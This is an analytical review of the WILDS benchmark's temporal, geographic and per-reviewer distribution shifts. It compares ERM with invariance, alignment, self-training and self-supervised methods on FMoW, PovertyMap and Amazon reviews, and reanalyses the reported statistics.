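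Sampling may explain some of the difference in results between the adapted methods and ERM. The adapted methods draw equally from each window, and 2012, the most recent training year, belongs to only one window. With three-year windows over FMoW's 11 training years, the formula gives nine domains, and images from 2012 make up about 4% of the sampled training images, compared with 28% under ERM. The published settings list three windows for FMoW rather than nine, so the actual share is uncertain. The main comparison does not include an ERM run with the same sampling.

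The accuracy drops in Wild-Time don't measure how much models typically lose with age, because Yao and colleagues tried a range of dates for dividing past from future and kept the one with the largest gap between ERM's ID and OOD accuracy. According to the paper's text, the FMoW training data ends in 2015, but the paper's image counts match training up to 2012 and testing on 2013 to 2017.

### Learning from the past alone

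Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether a model can generalize to future years without any data from them, not even the unlabelled images that a later extension of WILDS provides. They also chose all settings using past data. For each year in a dataset, they trained a model on the data available by then and tested it on the following years, up to six ahead for FMoW.

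The ERM baseline was trained on all the data collected so far. Another baseline, the latest model, was the previous year's network trained further on only the current year's data. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.1 (0.9) | 69.4 (0.8) | 42.8 (0.3) | 32.8 (0.4) |
| CORAL | 88.6 (1.2) | 68.7 (0.6) | 41.7 (0.0) | 31.8 (0.4) |
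| IRM | 90.2 (1.2) | 68.3 (0.6) | 39.4 (0.4) | 30.5 (0.5) |
| Group DRO | 86.4 (1.2) | 67.6 (0.6) | 40.6 (0.4) | 30.8 (0.4) |
| Latest model | 92.6 (0.5) | 70.6 (0.8) | 47.3 (0.3) | 32.3 (0.5) |

CORAL, IRM and Group DRO score below ERM on all four datasets. The FMoW scores are much lower than those in Wild-Time's fixed split, partly because they include models trained on only the first few years of images. IRM's figures for Yearbook and arXiv exactly match those of A-GEM, an unrelated method, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.

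On FMoW, ERM beats the latest model by half a point. The latest model beats ERM by 4.5 points on arXiv and 1.2 on HuffPost, so old data can hurt performance when language and subject matter change.

Madaan and colleagues also tried to use the order of the years, by extending the path of the network's weights. If $\theta_t$ is the vector of weights after year $t$, the extrapolated network has weights

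$$\tilde\theta=\theta_t+\alpha\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far to continue in the direction of the last year's change. This scored below the latest model on all four datasets, with 40.7% on arXiv, for example. In a separate experiment on news summaries, they let themselves choose $\alpha$ with future data. The best value was often below one and sometimes negative, which means that moving back towards the older weights worked better than moving forward.

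The experiment rules out only a simple kind of extrapolation. A method could instead model how the frequency of each land-use class changes in each region. That would not require extrapolating millions of weights, but it would still rest on an assumption about the future. Madaan and colleagues argue that progress depends less on new algorithms than on finding reasonable assumptions about how the data change and stating them openly.

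## Countries as domains in PovertyMap

PovertyMap also uses satellite images, but its main shift is between countries, and its label is a number instead of a class. In most African countries, national surveys of household wealth are at least four years apart. A model that estimates wealth from images could fill the gaps between surveys and cover countries that have no surveys.

The dataset covers 19,669 survey locations in 23 African countries from 2009 to 2016. Koh and colleagues call them villages, although about a third are urban. The label is an index of asset wealth, the first principal component (the weighted sum that varies most) of households' answers about what they own. Each image has seven channels from the Landsat satellite and an eighth for the brightness of lights at night. Each pixel is 30 metres wide, so a 224 × 224 image is about 6.7 km across.

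To protect privacy, the survey organization randomly shifts the published coordinates by up to 2 km for urban places and 10 km for rural ones. Images extend as little as 3.4 km from their centre, so some rural villages lie outside the image assigned to them.

The dataset is small enough to train on repeatedly, so WILDS divides the countries in five different ways, called folds. Each fold has about 10,000 training images from 13 or 14 countries. The OOD validation and OOD test sets each have about 4,000 images from four or five other countries. The ID validation and test sets together have about 2,000 more images from the training countries. According to *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the test countries in fold A are Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Mali and Rwanda.

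### Telling towns from countryside

The average asset index is positive in the urban areas of all 23 countries and mostly negative in the rural areas. A model can therefore reach a high overall correlation just by distinguishing urban areas from rural ones.

Suppose a third of the locations are urban, the two groups' average wealth differs by 2, and wealth has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The difference between the groups then contributes a variance of $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23\cdot 2^2=\tfrac89$. Take a model that gets both group averages right, has a correlation of $\rho$ with wealth inside each group, and scales its predictions to minimize squared error. Its overall correlation $r$ satisfies

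$$r^2=\frac{\tfrac89+\rho^2}{\tfrac89+1}.$$

A model that can only tell urban from rural areas has $\rho=0$ but still reaches $r=0.69$. If $\rho$ falls from 0.57 to 0.45, $r$ falls only from 0.80 to 0.76. ERM's actual results were similar. Its overall correlation dropped from 0.82 in familiar countries to 0.78 in unseen ones, while the lower of its urban and rural correlations dropped from 0.57 to 0.45.

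The official score, the lower of the urban and rural correlations, is usually the rural one, perhaps partly because many rural areas have little or no light at night. Even so, removing the night-light channel lowered the rural correlation in unseen countries by 0.06 and the overall correlation by 0.04. Correlation also depends on how much wealth varies within a group, so a model with equally large errors in both groups will have a lower correlation in the one where wealth varies less.

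### The baseline correlations

Koh and colleagues treated each country as a domain for CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. The table shows average correlations over the five folds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Overall, OOD test | Worst group, ID test | Worst group, OOD validation | Worst group, OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.78 (0.04) | 0.57 (0.07) | 0.51 (0.06) | 0.45 (0.06) |
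| CORAL | 0.78 (0.05) | 0.59 (0.03) | 0.52 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.06) |
| IRM | 0.77 (0.05) | 0.57 (0.08) | 0.53 (0.05) | 0.43 (0.07) |
| Group DRO | 0.75 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.11) | 0.46 (0.04) | 0.39 (0.06) |

CORAL and IRM performed slightly better than ERM on the validation countries and slightly worse on the test countries. Neither reduced the drop in performance from familiar to unseen countries, which was 0.12 for ERM, 0.15 for CORAL and 0.14 for IRM.

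Countries' average wealth ranges from about −0.4 to +0.8, so CORAL also penalizes features that track wealth accurately. Group DRO compares countries by squared error, which tends to be larger where wealth varies more, even if the model ranks villages equally well everywhere. It may therefore have concentrated on the countries with the widest spread of wealth, though no published run tests this.

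### Folds of unequal difficulty

Each fold has only one run, so the standard deviations in the table reflect differences between the held-out countries as well as the random seed. Some held-out groups resemble their training countries less than others do, so a method can have a large standard deviation even if its results barely depend on the seed.

All four methods face the same difficult folds. Suppose ERM scores 0.37, 0.41, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.53 on the five folds, and another method scores exactly 0.02 less on each. Both have a standard deviation of 0.06, so the gap between their averages looks negligible, yet ERM wins every time. A paired comparison subtracts the scores fold by fold before averaging. If two methods have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ across the folds, and their scores have a correlation of $c$, the standard error of the average difference is

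$$\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2-2c\,s_A s_B}{5}}.$$

The published averages don't reveal $c$. The table compares $c=0$, which amounts to ignoring the pairing, with an assumed value of 0.8.

| Method | Points below ERM | Standard error, $c=0$ | Standard error, $c=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| IRM | 0.02 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Group DRO | 0.06 | 0.038 | 0.017 |

With five folds, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If $c$ were 0.8, Group DRO's difference from ERM would pass that threshold, but those of CORAL and IRM would not. Even a paired test would overstate the evidence somewhat, because the folds share many training countries. Koh and colleagues report only averages over folds, so a paired comparison would need their results for each fold or new runs.

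*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) presents Fish, a method that tries to make the gradients of different domains agree, using five countries at a time on PovertyMap. The paper reports that, over three random seeds, Fish had the highest test correlation of the methods compared and a smaller standard deviation than the baselines. If all three seeds used the same fold, the small spread is no evidence that Fish is stable across countries.

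### When a metal roof means something else

Abelson and others used roof material to tell poor households from wealthier ones in Kenya and Uganda, where thatch indicated poverty and metal indicated wealth. Koh and colleagues point out that metal roofs may indicate poorer households in other countries.

The relation between input and label can differ by domain. As a simple example, suppose a feature $x$ measures how much metal roofing an image contains, relative to the average, and wealth equals $x$ in one country and $-x$ in another. With equal amounts of data from each, the best single weight on $x$ for both countries is zero, and IRM would also drop the feature. But $x$ predicts wealth perfectly within each country, so dropping it loses useful information.

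The reversal is hypothetical. Koh and colleagues name no country where it occurs, and elsewhere in the paper they cite the same study as evidence that roof type is a reliable sign of wealth. A Landsat pixel is also wider than most village houses, so a roof only contributes to the pixel's average colour. Their other example, crop health, seems better suited to these images. Healthy fields may indicate wealth, but how healthy they look also depends on climate and the type of crop.

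Even if the reversal is real, one network could work in both countries. Soil, vegetation and the layout of settlements may show which country an image comes from, and the network could learn to interpret roofs differently in each. But it would normally need labelled villages from both countries to learn this.

### Training on every country

The mixed-to-test comparison provides those labels. Koh and colleagues kept the training set at its usual size but drew it from all 23 countries, so it had fewer images from each. They then tested on remaining images from the usual two groups of countries.

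| Training set | Original training countries: overall | Rural | Urban | Test countries: overall | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 countries | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| All 23 countries | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

In the test countries, the rural correlation rose by 0.14, about four standard errors even without pairing the folds. It barely fell in the original training countries, although they now supplied fewer images. A single, fairly small network can therefore perform about equally well in all 23 countries, and the images from the test countries are not inherently harder to interpret.

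Image features may still have different meanings in different countries. The network may use signs of wealth that hold everywhere, or it may recognize different landscapes and apply a different rule to each. The two would produce similar scores, but only the first would help an invariance method that has no labels from the test countries.

Some of the gain may also come from memorizing places. Koh and colleagues split the villages within each country at random, so images in different splits can overlap, and nearby villages tend to have similar wealth. Yeh and others, who assembled the original dataset, prevented overlap between splits and found a much smaller drop from familiar to unseen countries. Koh and colleagues consider memorization reasonable because, as surveys cover more of a country, more of its villages will be close to a surveyed one. That reasoning applies to estimating wealth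 in the rest of a surveyed country, but not in a country with no survey.

### Coordinates instead of country labels

WILDS also supplies each village's approximate coordinates. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, compared invariance methods with models that use these coordinates. Their domains for PovertyMap were urban and rural areas, which match the official score more directly than countries do. The table shows a selection of their results, averaged over the five folds, with standard errors (not standard deviations) in brackets.

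| Method | Information about place | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 0.78 | 0.45 (0.03) |
| IRM | Urban or rural, training only | 0.77 | 0.41 (0.04) |
| CORAL | Urban or rural, training only | 0.76 | 0.39 (0.05) |
| Group DRO | Urban or rural, training only | 0.77 | 0.41 (0.04) |
| FiLM | Urban or rural | 0.80 | 0.43 (0.03) |
| FiLM | Coordinates, encoder trained from scratch | 0.81 | 0.56 (0.03) |
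| FiLM | Coordinates, pretrained encoder | 0.82 | 0.57 (0.03) |

Matching the domains to the score didn't help CORAL, IRM or Group DRO, all of which again scored below ERM.

On FMoW, Crasto and Rolf used regions as domains, which the WILDS team had not done, and started from a much larger pretrained network. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO had worst-region accuracy 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than ERM. None of these gains exceeds 1.6 standard errors, and average accuracy fell by about two points, so region labels offered at most a small benefit.

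The larger gains on PovertyMap came from FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation. An encoder turns the coordinates into a vector $\ell$. Two further layers compute a multiplier $\gamma(\ell)$ and an offset $\beta(\ell)$ for every image feature, so the features $g(x)$ become

$$\gamma(\ell)\odot g(x)+\beta(\ell),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. If $\gamma$ is positive for a roofing feature in one region and negative in another, the same roof counts towards wealth in the first and against it in the second. An invariance method tries to remove this kind of dependence on place, whereas FiLM makes use of it.

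The best FiLM model beat ERM by 0.12, or about 2.8 standard errors when the folds are treated as unpaired. It was the best of 12 combinations of encoder and network design, so its score may be slightly inflated. But FiLM scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with all four encoders, so the gain doesn't depend on a single combination. A design with a separate prediction layer for each domain scored between 0.46 and 0.48 across encoders.

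The pretrained encoder was trained on geotagged Flickr photographs, which might include some from the test countries. Any such overlap can't explain most of the gain, because an encoder trained from scratch reached 0.56. Crasto and Rolf also trained the encoders to predict whether a place is urban or rural, but leaving this out made no difference to the best model. The coordinates themselves seem to matter most. They may help because wealth changes gradually across borders, in which case the benefit should shrink with distance from the nearest training village.

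The score of 0.57 is close to the 0.60 from the mixed-to-test comparison, even though the model had no wealth labels from the test countries.

### Ranking villages and estimating their wealth

Newer and larger studies also find that wealth models transfer fairly well between countries, but few of them test this as strictly as WILDS does. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025), for example, divides its data by survey, so when it tests on Mali's 2018 survey, the training data include Mali's 2021 survey. *SustainBench* (2021) holds out whole countries and covers 86,936 locations in 48 countries, but it scores models by a single squared correlation, so telling towns from countryside again raises a model's score.

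Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, trained a large network called Tempov on three million pairs of unlabelled Landsat images and then adapted it to survey data from 34 African countries. Within each survey, they kept test locations spatially separate from training locations. A single model for all countries reached a squared correlation of 0.68, the same as models specialized for one country. Models trained without labels from the test country still exceeded 0.65, which corresponds to an overall correlation of about 0.81.

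Zheng and colleagues' results with Tempov support the WILDS finding that one model can work across many countries, and performance seems to drop only slightly in countries the model wasn't trained on. But the figures combine urban and rural areas, which can hide a much larger drop among villages. The study compared Tempov with other pretrained networks and standard models, not with invariance methods, so it doesn't show whether country labels would have helped.

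They also found that absolute wealth levels transferred less well than the ranking of places. Correlation ignores a constant error, such as overestimating every village in a country by the same amount. The coefficient of determination $R^2$, which compares the squared errors with the total variance of wealth, does not:

$$R^2=r^2-(r-k)^2-b^2.$$

Here $k$ is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of actual wealth, and $b$ is the average prediction error, measured in standard deviations of actual wealth. With $r^2=0.65$, an average error of half a standard deviation limits $R^2$ to at most 0.40 but doesn't change the correlation.

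A model with such an error could still find the poorest villages within one country, but it could mislead an agency that divides aid between countries. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* includes a separate term for each target country when it corrects a PovertyMap model's predictions. Fitting those terms requires some surveyed villages in each country.

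## Users as domains in Amazon reviews

The Amazon dataset has thousands of domains, one for each reviewer, compared with PovertyMap's 23 countries. A model reads the text of a product review and predicts its rating, from 1 to 5 stars. A company could train such a model on reviews from some of its customers and use it for all of them, and a high average accuracy could then hide customers for whom the model is usually wrong. WILDS therefore computes the model's accuracy for each reviewer and uses the 10th percentile as the official score.

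| Part of the data | Reviewers | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,252 | 245,502 |
| ID validation | 626 of the training reviewers | 46,950 |
| ID test | The other 626 | 46,950 |
| OOD validation | 1,334 new reviewers | 100,050 |
| OOD test | 1,334 more | 100,050 |

Koh and colleagues picked the reviewers at random from those with at least 150 reviews left after filtering. Each has exactly 75 reviews in the validation and test sets, and the training reviewers average 196 each in the training set. These customers review unusually often, so the results may not carry over to people who rarely write reviews.

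The 5,008 training reviewers given in the paper's main text seem to be left over from the first release. According to the WILDS package's release notes, the team later cut the number of reviewers to a quarter to speed up training, and a quarter of 5,008 is 1,252. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, which used the first release, lists 7,676 reviewers in all. That is 2,668 more than 5,008, and 2,668 is exactly twice 1,334, so the cut apparently affected only the training reviewers. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) also gives 1,252, and the package's second major release left the labelled data unchanged.

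### Scores that differ by one review

Each person has 75 test reviews, so one review changes that person's accuracy by 1.33 percentage points. In the range where the methods scored, the official score can therefore only be 52.0 (39 correct reviews), 53.3 (40) or 54.7 (41). Assuming three training runs per method, only one set of correct-review counts fits each published average and standard deviation. The table includes those counts, along with a control that gave all five star ratings equal total weight.

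| Method | 10th percentile, OOD test | Correct out of 75, by run | Average, OOD test | Average, ID test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 (0.8) | 40, 40, 41 | 71.9 (0.1) | 74.7 (0.1) |
| CORAL | 52.9 (0.8) | 39, 40, 40 | 71.1 (0.3) | 73.4 (0.3) |
| IRM | 52.4 (0.8) | 39, 39, 40 | 70.5 (0.3) | 72.9 (0.3) |
| Group DRO | 53.3 (0.0) | 40, 40, 40 | 70.0 (0.5) | 72.5 (0.3) |
| Equal class weights | 52.0 (0.0) | 39, 39, 39 | 68.6 (0.6) | 70.7 (0.4) |

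ERM's lead over IRM, the largest among the four main methods, amounts to one review per run. Group DRO's three models could still differ in accuracy for the lowest-scoring reviewers, despite the standard deviation of zero. If accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, about 20 of the 1,334 reviewers share each possible score near the 10th percentile, so a model can get slightly better or worse for many of them without changing the official figure. The average accuracy for the lowest-scoring tenth of reviewers would be a finer measure, because it would draw on about 10,000 reviews instead of 75.

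Average accuracy uses all 100,050 test reviews and separates the methods more clearly than 10th-percentile accuracy does. ERM leads CORAL by 0.8 points, IRM by 1.4 and Group DRO by 1.9. Each gap is more than four standard errors, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. ERM, CORAL and IRM rank in the same order on both measures, but Group DRO is second at the 10th percentile and last on average. Group DRO also has the smallest difference between the two measures (16.7 points, against about 18 for the others), but only because its average is lower.

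ERM lost 2.8 points of average accuracy on reviewers it had not trained on. The other three methods lost slightly less, 2.3 to 2.5 points, because they did worse on the reviewers they had trained on. The same thing happened on iWildCam.

The batch size on this dataset was eight reviews. Even if a batch contains just two reviewers, CORAL has only four reviews from each to estimate how their features differ. Both CORAL and IRM were tuned to a penalty weight of 1, which was the middle value tried for CORAL and the lowest for IRM. More training reviewers may not help much. Fish, the gradient-matching method, trained on all 5,008 reviewers in the first release, sampling five at a time. It matched ERM's 10th-percentile accuracy but had a lower average accuracy.

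### How much spread chance would produce

ERM's accuracy ranged from 12% for one test reviewer to 100% for another. Some of this variation would appear even if the model were equally good for everyone, because 75 reviews are a small sample. Koh and colleagues checked how much. If the model had a 71.9% chance of being right on every review, whoever wrote it, the number of correct reviews per person would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 75 tosses of a weighted coin. The standard deviation of a reviewer's accuracy would be

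$$\sqrt{\frac{0.719\times 0.281}{75}}\approx 0.052,$$

or 5.2 points. The 10th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, which gives about 65.3%. Koh and colleagues report 65.4%, and the actual figure was 53.8%.

Chance alone would thus produce a gap of 6.5 points between the average and the 10th percentile, whereas the observed gap is 18.1. It would be wrong to conclude that chance accounts for a third of the observed gap. When two independent sources of variation combine, their variances add, not their standard deviations. If both are roughly bell-shaped, real differences between reviewers would by themselves produce a gap of

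$$\sqrt{18.1^2-6.5^2}\approx 16.9 .$$

With unlimited test reviews for each person, the score would therefore rise only to about 55%. Nearly all of the gap reflects real differences in how well the model does from person to person.

### Why some reviewers are harder to predict

Differences in a model's accuracy across reviewers are not necessarily a failure of training. Koh and colleagues point out that some people may write reviews that give little indication of their rating. For example, "Arrived on Tuesday, fits the shelf" could come with three stars or five, and no model can predict which from the words alone.

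People may also use the scale differently. Suppose that 60% of the reviewers who write "does the job" always give five stars with it, and the other 40% always give four. The best prediction from the text is five stars, which is always right for the first group and always wrong for the second, so even a perfect model of the text would have very unequal accuracy across reviewers. CORAL and IRM are designed to remove whatever distinguishes one reviewer from another, which can't help the second group because predicting their ratings would require more information about the reviewer.

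*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests this idea. "Posterior drift" means that the relation between input and label changes across domains. The method gives a language model the review to be rated and 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings, on the hypothesis that writing style hints at rating habits. It beat ERM both on average and at the 10th percentile. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to come from missing information about the reviewer rather than from text that is impossible to interpret. The method needs earlier reviews, so it can't help with a customer's first one.

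An uneven mix of ratings is a less likely explanation. A model that favours the most common rating will do well for people who nearly always give that rating and badly for everyone else. But weighting the five ratings equally lowered the official score to 52.0%, and Koh and colleagues concluded that correcting for label imbalance is not enough.

Finally, the model may have learned patterns specific to the reviewers in its training set. Koh and colleagues cite Geva and others, who found that language models did well on examples from annotators seen in training but failed on examples from new ones. The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar reviewers fits this explanation, but it is small compared with the variation in accuracy between reviewers, which is almost as wide among those seen in training as among new ones.

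### Review data that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues also tried dividing Amazon reviews into domains by year and by product category, and reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, by year and by user. They left these four splits out of the benchmark because the performance drops were mostly modest. The experiments used up to a million training reviews and BERT, a larger model than the DistilBERT network in the main comparison.

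| Shift | Training data | Test data | Accuracy on the test data | Loss due to the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, years | 2000–2013 | 2014–2018 | 76.0 | At most 1.1 in any year |
| Amazon, categories | Four categories | 23 others | 69.4 to 91.2 | 7.8 for clothing, 2.0 for pet supplies, little or none for most others |
| Yelp, years | 2006–2013 | 2014–2019 | 76.0 | About 3 in the worst year |
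| Yelp, users | 11,856 reviewers | 1,600 others | 71.5 (10th percentile: 56.0) | None visible |

For years and categories, the last column compares the model with one trained on reviews from the test years or the test category. Without this comparison, the small loss over time would have looked like a gain, because the Amazon model was more accurate on later reviews (76.0%) than on those from its training years (75.0%). The model also scored higher on beauty products (83.1%), a category it had never seen, than on the four categories it had trained on (75.4%), because some categories are easier. The losses for small categories may be underestimates, since the comparison models had fewer reviews to learn from.

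The category experiment also compared a model trained only on book reviews with one trained on the same number of reviews drawn from books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics. The second model had higher test accuracy in 20 of the 23 unseen categories, and its average gain over all 23 was about 1.5 points. ERM achieved this gain through more varied training data, without using category labels.

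On Yelp, accuracy at the 10th percentile was 56.0% for both familiar and unfamiliar reviewers. Koh and colleagues described the variation between users as only modestly larger than chance, which would have put the 10th percentile at 60.1%. But Yelp reviewers had only 25 test reviews each, so each review changes a reviewer's accuracy by four points, and the observed 10th percentile is about one review below the chance level. The calculation used above for Amazon gives a real gap of about 10 points between the average and the 10th percentile. This is well below Amazon's 17 points but not negligible, and the four-point steps make the estimate imprecise.

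### The effect of choosing large drops

The Amazon splits by user, year and category all use the same collection of reviews and differ mainly in the metadata field that defines a domain. The split by user became a benchmark dataset, while the split by year produced almost no drop in performance. In satellite images, however, using years as domains coincided with a sharp drop in one region. The size of a shift therefore depends on both the data and the metadata field chosen.

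The Amazon user split qualified for WILDS because accuracy was unequal across reviewers, not because new reviewers were unfamiliar. ERM lost an average of 2.8 points on new reviewers, much less than the 7.8 points it lost on clothing.

WILDS keeps only shifts that cause large drops in performance, so it can show whether a method helps where ERM does badly, but not how much the method hurts where ERM does well. Suppose a method gains 5 points when a shift is severe and loses 1 point otherwise. It would look excellent on a benchmark of severe shifts, but if only one new deployment in ten involves such a shift, the average effect is $0.1\times5-0.9\times1=-0.4$ points. A developer usually can't tell in advance which case applies, because measuring the drop requires labelled data from the new domain. Running CORAL and IRM on the Amazon and Yelp shifts between years would give an estimate of the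 harm, since ERM's performance drops so little there that any sizeable difference would have to come from the methods themselves.

The selection of datasets should, if anything, have favoured the alternatives to ERM. Koh and colleagues looked for data on which ERM fails, which leaves other methods the most room to improve, and a dataset was more likely to qualify if ERM happened to do badly on it by chance. The failure of CORAL, IRM and Group DRO to beat ERM is therefore somewhat stronger evidence against them.

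On Amazon, though, the methods may have had little room to improve. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty between reviewers may explain part of the gap. Each reviewer has too few reviews for them to test, as they did with the New York police stops, whether training only on the worst-served group would help. If the reviewers with the lowest accuracy are mostly people whose ratings are hard to predict from their text, no method trained on the text alone could raise the official score by much, and the near-tie between the four methods is weak evidence about invariance.

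## Whether unlabelled data or newer invariance methods changed the result

The 2021 baselines trained without any data from the test domains. CORAL compared slides from three hospitals, but the fifth hospital might have differed from them in other respects. Later in 2021, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* introduced a second version of the benchmark that adds unlabelled examples. Developers can often get such data before using a model somewhere new, because hospitals store many slides that no pathologist has annotated and satellites photograph places that nobody has surveyed.

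The release adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets and leaves the labelled data, splits and scores unchanged. In the experiments, the team used unlabelled data from the test domains where available, and from additional domains otherwise.

| Dataset | Unlabelled data in the experiments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Photographs from 3,215 additional cameras, none of them test cameras | 819,120 |
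| Camelyon17 | Patches from 90 other slides at the test hospital | 600,030 |
| FMoW | Images from the test years, showing other places | 173,208 |
| PovertyMap | Other images from the test countries | 55,275 (fold A) |
| Amazon | Other reviews by the test reviewers, without the stars | 268,761 |

### Alignment when the test domain is visible

With unlabelled test data, CORAL no longer has to compare the training domains with one another. It compares the labelled training examples, $S$, with the unlabelled examples, $T$:

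$$\min_{w,\Phi}\; R_S(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\Big(\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2\Big).$$

The penalty now favours features that look the same at the training hospitals and the test hospital. It also doesn't use most of the metadata, since it treats all the training domains as one group.

The team also tested a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). It adds a second classifier $h$, which looks at the features of an example and guesses whether the example came from $S$ or $T$. Training improves these guesses while changing the features to make them harder:

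$$\min_{w,\Phi}\;\max_{h}\; R_S(w\circ\Phi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{dom}}(h\circ\Phi),$$

where $L_{\text{dom}}$ is the loss of $h$ on its guesses. CORAL matches only means and covariances, whereas DANN can penalize any difference that $h$ manages to detect.

Neither method has access to the labels in $T$, which causes a problem on Camelyon17. The labelled patches are half tumour and half normal. The team drew the unlabelled patches at random from whole slides, where about 95% of patches are normal, and expects them to be similarly skewed. A perfect tumour feature, equal to 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, would have a mean of 0.5 in the labelled data and about 0.05 in the unlabelled data, so CORAL would penalize it by $0.45^2\approx0.20$ for the difference in means alone. DANN's second classifier could assign every tumour patch to the labelled set and, with equal numbers of patches from both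 sets, be right for about 91% of those tumour patches. Both penalties therefore push the network to weaken the feature it most needs. No published run measures how much harm this label shift does.

### Methods that use unlabelled data without alignment

The team compared CORAL and DANN with methods from two other families, neither of which tries to make feature distributions match across domains.

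Self-training methods use a model's own predictions as labels for the unlabelled data. Pseudo-Label generates new labels for every training batch. FixMatch uses the model's prediction for a lightly altered image as the label for a heavily altered version of the same image. Noisy Student trains a "teacher" model to convergence on the labelled data, uses it to label the unlabelled data, and then trains a "student" model on both sets.

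Self-supervised methods learn features from the unlabelled data before using the labels. SwAV assigns images to clusters and trains the network to put differently altered versions of an image in the same cluster. For text, masked language modelling hides some words and trains the network to fill them in.

The team tuned each method separately by random search and chose models by their performance on the labelled OOD validation data. On the four image datasets below, every method used the same strong augmentation, which randomly alters images and blanks out patches. The team also ran ERM without this augmentation.

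| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | PovertyMap | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | 30.6 (1.1) | 70.8 (7.2) | 33.7 (1.5) | 0.50 (0.07) | 54.2 (0.8) |
| ERM, augmented | 32.2 (1.2) | 82.0 (7.4) | 34.8 (1.5) | 0.49 (0.06) | – |
| CORAL | 27.9 (0.4) | 77.9 (6.6) | 34.1 (0.6) | 0.36 (0.08) | 53.3 (0.0) |
| DANN | 31.9 (1.4) | 68.4 (9.2) | 34.6 (1.7) | 0.33 (0.10) | 53.3 (0.0) |
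| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 (0.4) | 67.7 (8.2) | 33.7 (0.2) | – | 52.3 (1.1) |
| FixMatch | 31.0 (1.3) | 71.0 (4.9) | 32.1 (2.0) | 0.30 (0.11) | – |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 (0.7) | 86.7 (1.7) | 37.8 (0.6) | 0.42 (0.11) | – |
| SwAV | 29.0 (2.0) | 91.4 (2.0) | 36.3 (1.0) | 0.45 (0.05) | – |
| Masked language model | – | – | – | – | 53.9 (0.7) |

These are the official OOD scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The team did not augment the text, so Amazon has only one ERM score.

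### Alignment against an equally augmented baseline

On all five datasets, CORAL and DANN scored below ERM trained with the same augmentation. Some of the gaps are too small to matter, such as both gaps on FMoW and DANN's 0.3-point gap on iWildCam. But DANN trails ERM by 13.6 points on Camelyon17 and CORAL trails it by 4.3 points on iWildCam, and both gaps are more than three standard errors.

How well alignment compares with ERM depends heavily on whether the ERM baseline uses augmentation. Against ERM without augmentation, alignment would have won four of the ten comparisons, including a 7-point lead for CORAL on Camelyon17. CORAL's score there is also 18 points higher than in the 2021 baselines, but this is not clear evidence that unlabelled data helped, because augmentation alone raised ERM by 11 points. The augmentation includes random colour changes that imitate differences in staining.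 When both methods use augmentation, CORAL is 4.1 points behind ERM, with a standard error of about 3.1.

On PovertyMap, adding unlabelled images from the test countries seems to have made alignment worse. CORAL was within 0.01 of ERM in the original comparison but trailed it by 0.13 here. Its correlation in the training countries was also well below ERM's (0.54 against 0.66), so poor transfer was not the only problem. The data or the task may be partly responsible, because the other methods also did worse than ERM, including SwAV, which does not align domains. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* notes that few methods for unlabelled data were designed for predicting a number, or for satellite images with more than three colour channels.

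A faulty implementation probably doesn't explain DANN's results. The team ran the same code on DomainNet, an older benchmark, training models on labelled photographs to recognize objects in sketches. All the methods tested there except CORAL beat ERM.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* calls the results mixed, with clear successes only on Camelyon17 and FMoW, from Noisy Student and SwAV. On Camelyon17, SwAV gained 9.4 points over augmented ERM and cut the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 to 2.0. On FMoW, Noisy Student gained 3.0 points, about three standard errors, while SwAV's gain of 1.5 could be chance. FixMatch, like Noisy Student, combines pseudo-labels with altered images, but it scored 11 points below ERM on Camelyon17. The team suspects that updating the pseudo-labels in every batch, before the model has learned the task, hurts generalization.

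SwAV and Noisy Student encourage one kind of invariance by training the network to treat altered versions of an image alike. MBDG did something similar on Camelyon17 with learned colour changes. In each case the network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. The domain labels only affect which unlabelled images it trains on.

The alignment results do not rule out better uses of the metadata. The method treats all 243 training cameras as a single group, so it can't distinguish differences between habitats from differences between two cameras in the same forest. The team suggested methods that align several training and test domains separately, and noted that the unlabelled images also have camera labels.

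### What the missing labels were worth

For some datasets, the team had the true labels of the "unlabelled" data and could train ERM with those labels. This shows how much a method could gain if it recovered every label correctly.

| Dataset | ERM | Best method with unlabelled data | ERM with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
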